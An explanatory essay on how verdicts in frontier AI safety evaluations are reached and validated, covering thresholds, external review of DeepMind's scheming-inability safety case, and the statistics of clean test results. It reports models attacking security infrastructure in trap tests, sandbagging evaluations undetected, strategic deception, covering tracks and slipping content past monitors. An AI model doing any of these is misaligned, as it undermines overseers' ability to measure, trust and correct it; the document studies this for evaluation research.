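# Pass and fail verdicts in AI safety evaluation: how they are validated and what distorts them

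## What a pass or fail verdict says and how it can be wrong

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests what the model can do, how well the protections around it hold, or how it behaves when it works on its own. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run these evaluations before release, and government institutes and non-profit groups run others. Someone then has to judge from the scores whether the model meets a stated safety criterion, and that judgment is the verdict. Developers use it to decide which protections to put in place, who gets access, and sometimes whether to release the model.

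### From threshold to verdict

A verdict starts with a threshold, a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which the developer says it will act differently. Evaluators then choose or build tests relevant to that threshold. A decision rule defines which results count as crossing it, and whoever applies the rule reaches the verdict.

OpenAI went through these steps in public with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions given in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The first is that the model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits) with no human help. The second is that, given only a broad goal, the model can devise and carry out a new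 kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that Astra might have been trained on data that included those vulnerabilities, so it assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host machine, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

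OpenAI concluded from this that Astra meets the threshold. The conclusion looks well founded, but the last step takes a good deal of judgement. The two conditions contain no number, and no benchmark score settles whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out a stricter aim, which is eventually to attach a set of evaluations to each threshold and define beforehand which results would count as above it. A developer that set its rule this way could not quietly change it after seeing the scores.

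Thresholds also change, so two verdicts of "below the threshold" from different months may refer to different thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

A pass or fail verdict involves four parties: the developer, the commissioning party that orders the test and sets its terms, the evaluator who runs it, and the reader who decides how far to believe the result. The developer often fills the first three roles. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran its own tests, arranged for outside ones and announced the verdicts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of the outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

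METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It worked under an unpaid agreement and had access to the model for 10 business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its own determination on AI research. The two statements are compatible, but a reader who saw only Anthropic's could easily mistake METR's work for a check on the verdict.

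### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Astra both failed and passed, because OpenAI judged it against several criteria. A capability claim is about the most a model could do with good prompts and tools. A safeguard claim is about the protections, such as trained refusals and automatic filters, meant to stop users from misusing that ability. Behaviour is separate from both, because a model with dangerous skills may follow its instructions strictly and a much weaker one may cheat.

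According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of firms that build frontier models, developers typically work in two stages. Internal teams first check whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they have to assess whether their mitigations reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A model that fails the capability check can therefore still be released. For example, OpenAI placed Astra at Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release.

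The evidence for the other two claims differs considerably from a hacking benchmark. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To test behaviour, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and added traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran this comparison without its production safeguards, so the results apply to the models alone, not to the product people use.

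Astra's zero is a null result, meaning the testers looked for the harmful behaviour and did not observe it. OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publishing it, to add that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The three claims also depend on one another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being caught, though OpenAI found it better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. For any model with this ability, a low score on a capability test supports a "below" verdict only if the model was trying, so the capability claim depends on a claim about behaviour.

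Anthropic combines the claims explicitly when it assesses the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting against its developer's intentions. The argument in its August report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the remaining risk. It rated the overall risk "low". Anthropic had previously rated it "very low", but raised the rating after incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

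### Four kinds of verdict

Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 and novel weapons is a clear example of "below the threshold". Its policy has two levels for chemical and biological risk. On its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its model reports, Anthropic (2026) describes a CB-1 model as one that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns the development of new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its stated reason for not placing the model at CB-2 is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

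Anthropic then concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 also stays below the higher thresholds, because it is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests. In October 2026 it gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, the same verdict (CB-1 and not CB-2) on similar grounds, using only automated tests for chemical and biological risk. It is reasonable not to spend weeks of expert time on a model that is weaker overall, but such a model can still do better on particular tasks. Haiku 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although it struggled to use the predictions to design anything.

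The second kind of verdict is "at or above the threshold", such as OpenAI's designation of Astra on 1 September. OpenAI had earlier issued a verdict of the third kind, in which a model is treated as above a threshold because nobody can show that it is below. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical capability on the basis of preliminary evaluations. It therefore tightened security around Astra, paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new requirements, and set up monitoring for risky actions in all of its agentic uses, where the model takes actions as well as answering questions.

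Anthropic's wording for CB-1 ("we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities") commits the company to the safeguards but doesn't make clear whether Anthropic has demonstrated the capability or merely declined to rule it out.

Sometimes the evidence supports no conclusion. The tests may have been too few or too easy, or the evaluator may have had too little access. Developers rarely announce this verdict, perhaps because it is of little use to them. The closest example in the documents on Opus 5.5 is METR's statement that its summary is not an attempt to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. That differs from an inconclusive verdict because METR left the question out of its scope.

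"Cannot be ruled out" and "no conclusion possible" can rest on the same evidence. An inconclusive test leads to stricter controls if the decision rule requires proof of safety, but it works as a pass if the rule requires proof of danger, whatever the evaluator writes in the report.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a pass verdict on a model that breaches the safety criterion, and a false fail is a fail verdict on a model that meets it.

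Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test fails 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. So 80 dangerous models fail and 20 pass, while 90 safe models fail and 810 pass. Now suppose pressure from the developers turns half of the fails in each group into passes.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, no pressure | 20 | 810 | 830 | 2.4% |
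| Fails, no pressure | 80 | 90 | 170 | 52.9% |
| Passes, with pressure | 60 | 855 | 915 | 6.6% |
| Fails, with pressure | 40 | 45 | 85 | 52.9% |

Without a test, 10% of the released models would be dangerous, so even this mediocre test helps a lot. Pressure undoes more than half of that improvement and triples the number of dangerous models that pass, from 20 to 60. A reader of a single pass report cannot tell whether it was produced under pressure.

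In both worlds, more than half of the fails are false, so a developer that disputes a fail is right slightly more often than wrong and can be sincere. When evaluators give way, the developer usually has a good case, but 40 additional dangerous models still pass.

The figures depend heavily on how many of the models are dangerous. If 500 of the 1,000 were dangerous, the same test without any pressure would pass 100 dangerous models and 450 safe ones, so 18% of its passes would be false. The same test can therefore be adequate for weak models but inadequate for stronger ones if more of them are dangerous.

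The example also assumes that verdicts are independent, which real verdicts are not. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly by comparison with Mythos 5.1, and then Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 partly by comparison with Opus 5.5, so a false pass for Mythos 5.1 could have led to false passes for the other three. Testing in tiers has a related weakness. The AI Security Institute describes a scheme in which only a worrying result from quick automated tests triggers slower work by experts, so the experts would not investigate a danger that the quick tests missed. The institute lists false negatives in the early tiers as an open problem.

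Developers can reduce false passes by accepting more false fails, as they do under a rule of "treat as above unless ruled out". OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Such checks provide needed protection when a fail verdict is right, but after a false fail they disrupt work for no benefit. Later evidence supported the cautious verdict on Astra in August. A cautious policy will sometimes lead to verdicts that later evidence contradicts, but it can still be the right policy.

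### What it takes to validate a verdict

Validating a verdict means finding out whether it is correct. Rerunning the test is only part of this, because the scores can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessors' work into three functions, which differ in the errors they can catch.

Confirmation means examining the developer's own assessment. Assessors may repeat the tests, which can expose coding mistakes, biased scoring or results that change with small changes in the prompt. They may review the method, for example by asking whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of general microbiology. Or they may check all the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, where the Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the flaws that reviewers find. Each approach can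 miss problems. For example, a review of the method will not reveal errors that appear only when the test runs, and a review of the reasoning includes no new tests.

The second function, robustness, means testing the same safety claim with different methods that the assessor chooses. One example is adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. Using different methods matters because an exact repeat of a badly designed test will reproduce the bad answer.

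The third function is supplementation, in which the assessor provides the developer with expertise or extra labour, for example by designing a test in a specialised field. The Forum says that this is less about evaluating safety claims, so it may improve a verdict without checking it. When a developer announces that outsiders "tested" a model, it could mean any of the three functions. METR chose its own tasks for Opus 5.5 and had no threshold to verify, so its work resembles a robustness assessment of a related question.

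Staff at the AI Security Institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a model as safe. They said they had a long way to go before they could claim to draw out anything close to the most that a well-motivated actor could get from a model. They wrote this between the Seoul AI summit of 2024 and the institute's change of name in February 2025. The institute has since added a note about its new name to the page, and the statement on certification remains.

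In the autumn of 2026, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it was very difficult to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. But he did not consider them worthless, and saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, said evaluation results were among the best available evidence on model safety, but that it was hard to tell at any given moment whether they were sufficient.

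## The assumptions between a test result and a safety claim

Most "below the threshold" verdicts rest on an inability argument: the model failed the dangerous task in our test, so it cannot cause the harm. The test shows only that the model failed the task. Concluding that it cannot cause the harm requires four further premises, and the test doesn't establish any of them.

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out assumptions of this kind in two 2024 papers, after other researchers had already discussed the limits of evaluations. *Declare and Justify* lists the assumptions behind evaluations and argues that regulators should make developers publish and justify them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* considers which conclusions evaluations could ever support.

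The argument is easiest to follow backwards. Suppose the model could cause the harm. Then:

1. It would do so by a route on the evaluators' list of threats.
2. A model that could take that route could also do the proxy task, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one.
3. A model that could do the proxy task would have done it in the test.
4. What holds for the model in the test also holds for the system that people use, and for later versions.

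The argument is that the model cannot cause the harm because it did not do the proxy task. The logic is valid, so any weakness lies in the four premises. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 66%. If a premise were false, the model might still be safe, but the failed test would no longer be a good reason to think so.

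Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) turns the argument into a decision rule. If a model reaches none of the framework's capability levels, DeepMind deems its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities that the harm requires. The framework calls for a safety case only when a model reaches a critical level, so a "below" verdict needs none, even though it depends on all four premises.

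### The list of threats

For cyberattacks, evaluators can build the list from past attacks. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It split each attack into seven phases and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI might automate. If future attackers work in broadly similar ways, such a list should cover most of what matters. Barnett and Thiergart think the premise may be justifiable for misuse by people, provided evaluators can find every route the attackers could.

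The premise fails when a threat is missing from the list. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, so its earlier verdicts of "no critical level reached" were made without a manipulation threshold. DeepMind says its threat models for the automation of AI research are abstract and lack historical data, and it sets the thresholds for that risk by overall judgement.

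The list is hardest to complete when the model itself is the threat, because the list would have to include routes that no person has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that was also trained on genomic data and might spot biological threats that humans miss.

### The proxy task

Failing a proxy task is evidence of safety only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task, even if not sufficient. DeepMind's multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry are meant to meet this condition. In DeepMind's view, an attacker needs such knowledge and much else, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is only weak evidence of danger. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, is a clearer example. It covers a small part of what AI researchers do, and a model that can't do that part is unlikely to speed up the whole job.

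DeepMind's cybersecurity verdict on Gemini 3 Pro shows how the premise can fail. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, each of which tests a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. This put it past the alert threshold, which DeepMind sets below the critical level as an early warning. The model then solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate whole attacks, and DeepMind took these preliminary results to confirm that the model was below the critical level.

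But that level is about how much the model helps human attackers, and DeepMind itself writes that even partial automation of key skills could reduce the resources an attack requires. An experienced attacker who wants one tool written does not need a model that can run the entire operation, so the zero out of 13 is weaker evidence than it appears.

Gemini 3 Pro also solved two of the 11 challenges through shortcuts their designers had not intended. DeepMind counted both as solved, which seems right, since its experts judged that the shortcuts made the tasks only slightly easier. But designers who did not foresee a shortcut in a test can hardly rule out unforeseen shortcuts in the real task.

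### Elicitation

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. To assess misuse risk, they only need to draw out stronger performance than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible if evaluators have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to train it further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals the model.

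DeepMind has a good argument of this kind for AI research. It does not expect any other group to work significantly harder at getting AI to do AI research, so its own experience with its models is strong evidence of what they can do there. The argument does not apply to hacking or weapons, where DeepMind accepts that others may put in far more effort than its testers.

Barnett and Thiergart give GPT-4 Turbo as an example of failed elicitation. It exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one evaluation and 71% when another team gave it better supporting software. They conclude that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability. OpenAI's framework is partly consistent with this conclusion, since it treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound, as Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*.

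The lack of an upper bound on a model's abilities matters less for misuse, because the likely attacker's skill limits which abilities they can draw out in practice. A model acting on its own has no such limit. It might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out, or it might deliberately underperform on the tests.

### The deployed system and later versions

Developers often test one version of a model and release another. DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. It then ran general capability tests on the final version, found no material change, and did some limited extra testing as a precaution. That is a reasonable way to apply the earlier verdict to the final version. For the stealth tests described below, DeepMind relied on the same general comparison and expected the final version to perform similarly.

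Verdicts on one generation of models apply less well to the next. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved six of the 12 hard cybersecurity challenges. Alert thresholds are meant to give developers time to react, but Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The next model may go from below the threshold to dangerous between one test and the next, or a single advance may produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together.

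Barnett and Thiergart want regulation that stops development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions. They also hold that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for autonomous systems, so the rule would probably halt most work on the most capable models. DeepMind takes a milder approach. Like OpenAI with Astra, it adds protections when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level. DeepMind could not rule this out for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks until further analysis cleared the model. This approach works only when the developer notices its doubt, so it does not protect against an assumption that the developer wrongly believes.

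### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The safety case has two branches.

In one branch, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause the harm. The first is top human-level stealth, the ability to get around oversight as well as the most skilled people could. DeepMind supported this requirement with an analogy to employees, arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, and that an AI under comparable oversight would have to be as skilled as they are. The second is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. DeepMind cited expert consensus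 for this requirement.

In the other branch, DeepMind claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. The evidence is the model's poor performance on five stealth evaluations and eleven situational awareness evaluations, all of them proxy tasks. DeepMind assumes that severe harm requires both abilities, so lacking either one would rule it out. DeepMind could therefore be wrong about one ability and the conclusion would still stand. That margin for error disappears if a model could cause severe harm with only one of them.

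Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked this whole argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the non-profit SaferAI. Each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They examined the reasoning and the published results but ran no tests on the model.

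They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to create. The method involves breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, then searching for defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a step if true. The case is complete when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

All six read the case alone before discussing it, to avoid influencing one another. Two of them then each reviewed one branch step by step and criticised each other's work. The team also mapped routes to severe harm, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's tendency to look for confirmation.

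Their appendix lists 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. DeepMind deserves credit for its openness, but it had not resolved those ten. It said the case would hold in the near future anyway, without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable.

### What the case left undefined

The reviewers found a problem with the main claim before they reached any evidence. DeepMind's diagram states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text of the paper is narrower and more cautious. It discusses harm through scheming in an internal deployment and describes the model as "almost certainly incapable".

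DeepMind did not define "severe harm". In another paper it had left the exact threshold for society to decide, so the reviewers defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind also did not specify whether the system in its claim was the bare model or the model with its harness (the tools, memory and control software through which it acts). The reviewers described a realistic deployment with 11 components, including access controls, monitors and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's evaluations tested one of them. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

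In its main text, the review criticizes the case for not justifying how long it would remain valid. According to an appendix, DeepMind did give an informal limit, "immediate successors" within four months, but did not tie it to anything measurable. The omission is serious because the case depends on the model lacking abilities that developers are trying to improve. A more useful agent has to understand its situation and plan creatively, and both abilities would also make it better at scheming.

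### Does severe harm require great stealth?

The reviewers dispute the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and their best-known examples are two software failures. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone needing to hide anything.

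Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion minimum, so it isn't a counter-example by their own definition. The CrowdStrike case meets that definition and refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it.

The CrowdStrike outage does less damage to DeepMind's argument, which was about sabotage. CrowdStrike's engineers were not trying to cause harm, so the outage does not show how much stealth a saboteur would need. It does show that a single change can be enough to cause serious harm, and that the person who makes it doesn't have to stay hidden afterwards. A model that could recognise such a change and get it through review might need only moderate stealth, though whether it could do so reliably is still unknown. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank where a trader concealed huge unauthorised positions. That case is a closer match because the trader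 hid his actions deliberately, but the reviewers do not develop it, and DeepMind could reply that he was unusually good at hiding.

A stronger objection is that AI systems differ from employees. They work faster and produce more than people can realistically check, and many copies of one model can share the same fault. DeepMind had listed several of these differences as defeaters. In its own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. If oversight of AI is weaker than oversight of staff, a model needs less stealth to evade it than the safety case assumes.

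The reviewers found that the literature DeepMind cited for the awareness requirement supports a weaker claim, that awareness is a matter of degree and is relevant to safety. It does not establish that severe harm requires at least "basic" awareness. One of the cited papers also describes alignment failures that require no situational awareness.

### How much the failed tests prove

The reviewers then used confirmation theory to assess how strongly the test results support each claim. This involves comparing how likely a result would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

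Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it fails the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 3%. But if a model with the ability would fail 70% of the time, perhaps because the test also requires patience or skill with tools, the same result lowers the chance only to about 16%.

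For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reviewers graded the support in words instead of giving such figures, because they thought the inputs would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment. Their grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

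Two of the five stealth evaluations provided most of the useful evidence. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, which meant spotting an opportunity, removing the traces and avoiding later detection. In the other, it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. A test of strategic rule-breaking provided less useful evidence because a model could fail it through poor planning.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the set was closer to three distinct tests. Nearly every test also took place within a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use.

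The reviewers' most basic objection concerns sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which OpenAI found Astra capable of. DeepMind's conclusion is meant to hold even if the model is misaligned, so DeepMind cannot assume that the model performed as well as it could. DeepMind had acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers found no measure in the case to prevent sandbagging and no argument for ruling it out.

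The reviewers also noted that safety engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. No known method can establish such a low probability by testing a system only from the outside. By that standard, evaluations alone could not justify a pass for any model with access to important systems. They therefore also want evidence about the developer, including how it controls changes to the model and whether anyone has the authority to stop a release.

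### Praise, and what happened to the argument

The reviewers called the safety case "an excellent concrete argument to inspect". They praised its clear structure, its thoughtful evaluations and DeepMind's decision to release them openly. They also liked the choice to argue from inability, which avoids the harder task of proving that a model is aligned. They thought its gaps reflected the state of the whole field. The review includes no reply from DeepMind.

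How serious the criticism is depends on what the case was for. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as exploratory research. They concluded that the case did not justify the pass, but they did not claim that the pass was false or that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

Google DeepMind relied on the inability argument again in its Gemini 3 Pro report of November 2025, before the review appeared in April 2026. In that report, outside testers found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges.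 Because Google DeepMind was now using the inability argument to discount evidence of bad behaviour, the argument's weaknesses mattered more than they would in a research exercise.

The argument's formal status has also changed. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 described its misalignment levels as exploratory and did not use them to decide which risks were acceptable. The April 2026 version has a level for stealth and situational awareness that does count towards that decision. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the level's definition "notably vague" and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

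The margin may be shrinking. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that DeepMind reported gains on its misalignment tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed in February 2026, but considered the model too inconsistent to reach the level. A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the model can sometimes do the tasks than if it always fails them, because a widely used model gets many attempts.

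In August 2026, Barrett and Bloomfield returned to DeepMind's case with a different team in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They imagined a robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write safety-critical software. They used DeepMind's case as a starting point for the company's own, but removed its premise about oversight. They also reported that customers would benefit from safety cases for the models they build on, but that developers do not currently make them available.

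### Recommendations for future reviews

Drawing on what they had lacked, the reviewers advise later teams to find out first which decision the case supports, and then to obtain a definition of the harm, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the conditions under which the case expires. Teams should work out the routes to harm and the weakest steps for themselves before they read the developer's analysis, so that it does not shape what they look for. They should also write counter-cases. The reviewers were less enthusiastic about formally weighing the evidence. They found the exercise instructive but its outputs "not directly useful".

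Developers should provide the full design of each evaluation, including the prompts, tools, pass marks and any measures against sandbagging. They should explain why each proxy task represents the real danger and what evidence would overturn the conclusion. Ideally, trusted reviewers would run evaluations themselves. Otherwise, they would need at least logs, output from the monitors, examples of failures and near misses, and proof that the controls were in use. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists and explain its role in the argument. The reviewers also want the safety case to name the company as its author, not individual employees, because the company is responsible for the release and staff may take criticism personally.

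These measures would have settled many of the questions about scope with little effort. They would help less with proxy tasks and elicitation, where often nobody knows how to justify the premise.

The reviewers also recommend several rounds of exchange with the developer. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of reconstructing it. But their single round took three months, whereas METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days. They leave open whether a review like theirs could fit into a commercial release schedule.

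## How much a clean test result can prove

A model can pass a test by luck even when the proxy task is good and the elicitation is thorough. A model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 500 has a 55% chance of giving none in 300 test prompts. Evaluators can at least calculate how much luck might have contributed to a pass.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator sends a model n prompts and sees no harmful output. If the model's true harm rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

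AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs on any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful outputs is about 3/520, or 0.58%. A model at that bound would produce about 5,800 harmful outputs per million similar requests.

A clean result from only a few trials puts a very loose upper limit on a model's true success rate. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 challenges in which DeepMind simulated whole cyberattacks. If those 13 were a random sample, the model might still succeed at about a fifth of all such attacks.

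The bound means that a model with a harm rate of 0.58% or more would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time, not that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below that. The chance that the model is dangerous also depends on how likely that was before the test, so a developer with good reason to suspect a model should find the same clean result less reassuring.

### How far a clean result should move belief

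In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model has an elevated harm rate u, and under the other, it has an acceptable rate s. The likelihood ratio for a clean result in n trials is:

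((1 − u) / (1 − s))ⁿ

The strength of a clean test result as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result if the risk is elevated divided by the chance of one if the risk is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is elevated and a rate of 0.05% is acceptable. A benchmark of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of a clean result at the elevated rate and a 77.1% chance at the acceptable rate, a likelihood ratio of 0.77. For someone who started at even odds, a clean result lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 43.5%, which is a small change for a whole benchmark.

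The evidence is weak partly because of the hypotheses Kaur chose. Kaur compares each rate with half that rate because safety reports often claim a 50% reduction, and a difference that small is hard to detect. If the comparison were instead with a model that never produces the harmful output, the same clean result would lower the chance of elevated risk to about 37%.

The harm rate matters much more, as the table shows. The last column covers what Kaur calls false certification, a clean result from a model with an elevated harm rate.

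| Elevated harm rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 prompts at this rate | Chance of elevated risk after a clean result, starting from even odds | Prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 43.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49.3% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 299,572 |

At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, because the chance of seeing none is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%. This is the rule of three in reverse. A benchmark of modest size can therefore give good evidence about fairly common harms, and Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

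Requiring a clean result can also fail acceptable models. A model with an acceptable harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of producing no harmful output across 299 prompts, so the rule would fail 78% of such models. Evaluators can reduce these false fails by using more prompts and allowing a few harmful outputs.

A single harmful output can lower the estimated risk. If a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, seeing only one harmful output in 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 13%, because a model with that rate would produce about five. The effect reverses for rarer harms. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful output raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 61%. A harmful output that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it, a possibility that no number of clean results could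 rule out.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong verdict would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials. If the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even that many clean trials would not halve the odds that risk is elevated. The rates of the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, are disputed and mostly unmeasured, so Kaur does not claim that they are this low. If they are, developers will need other kinds of evidence.

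### Why attack success rates mislead

Sending more prompts is an inefficient way to gain evidence. Evaluators gain it faster with a procedure that usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against safe ones. A campaign by expert attackers who adapt to the model's answers might be such a procedure.

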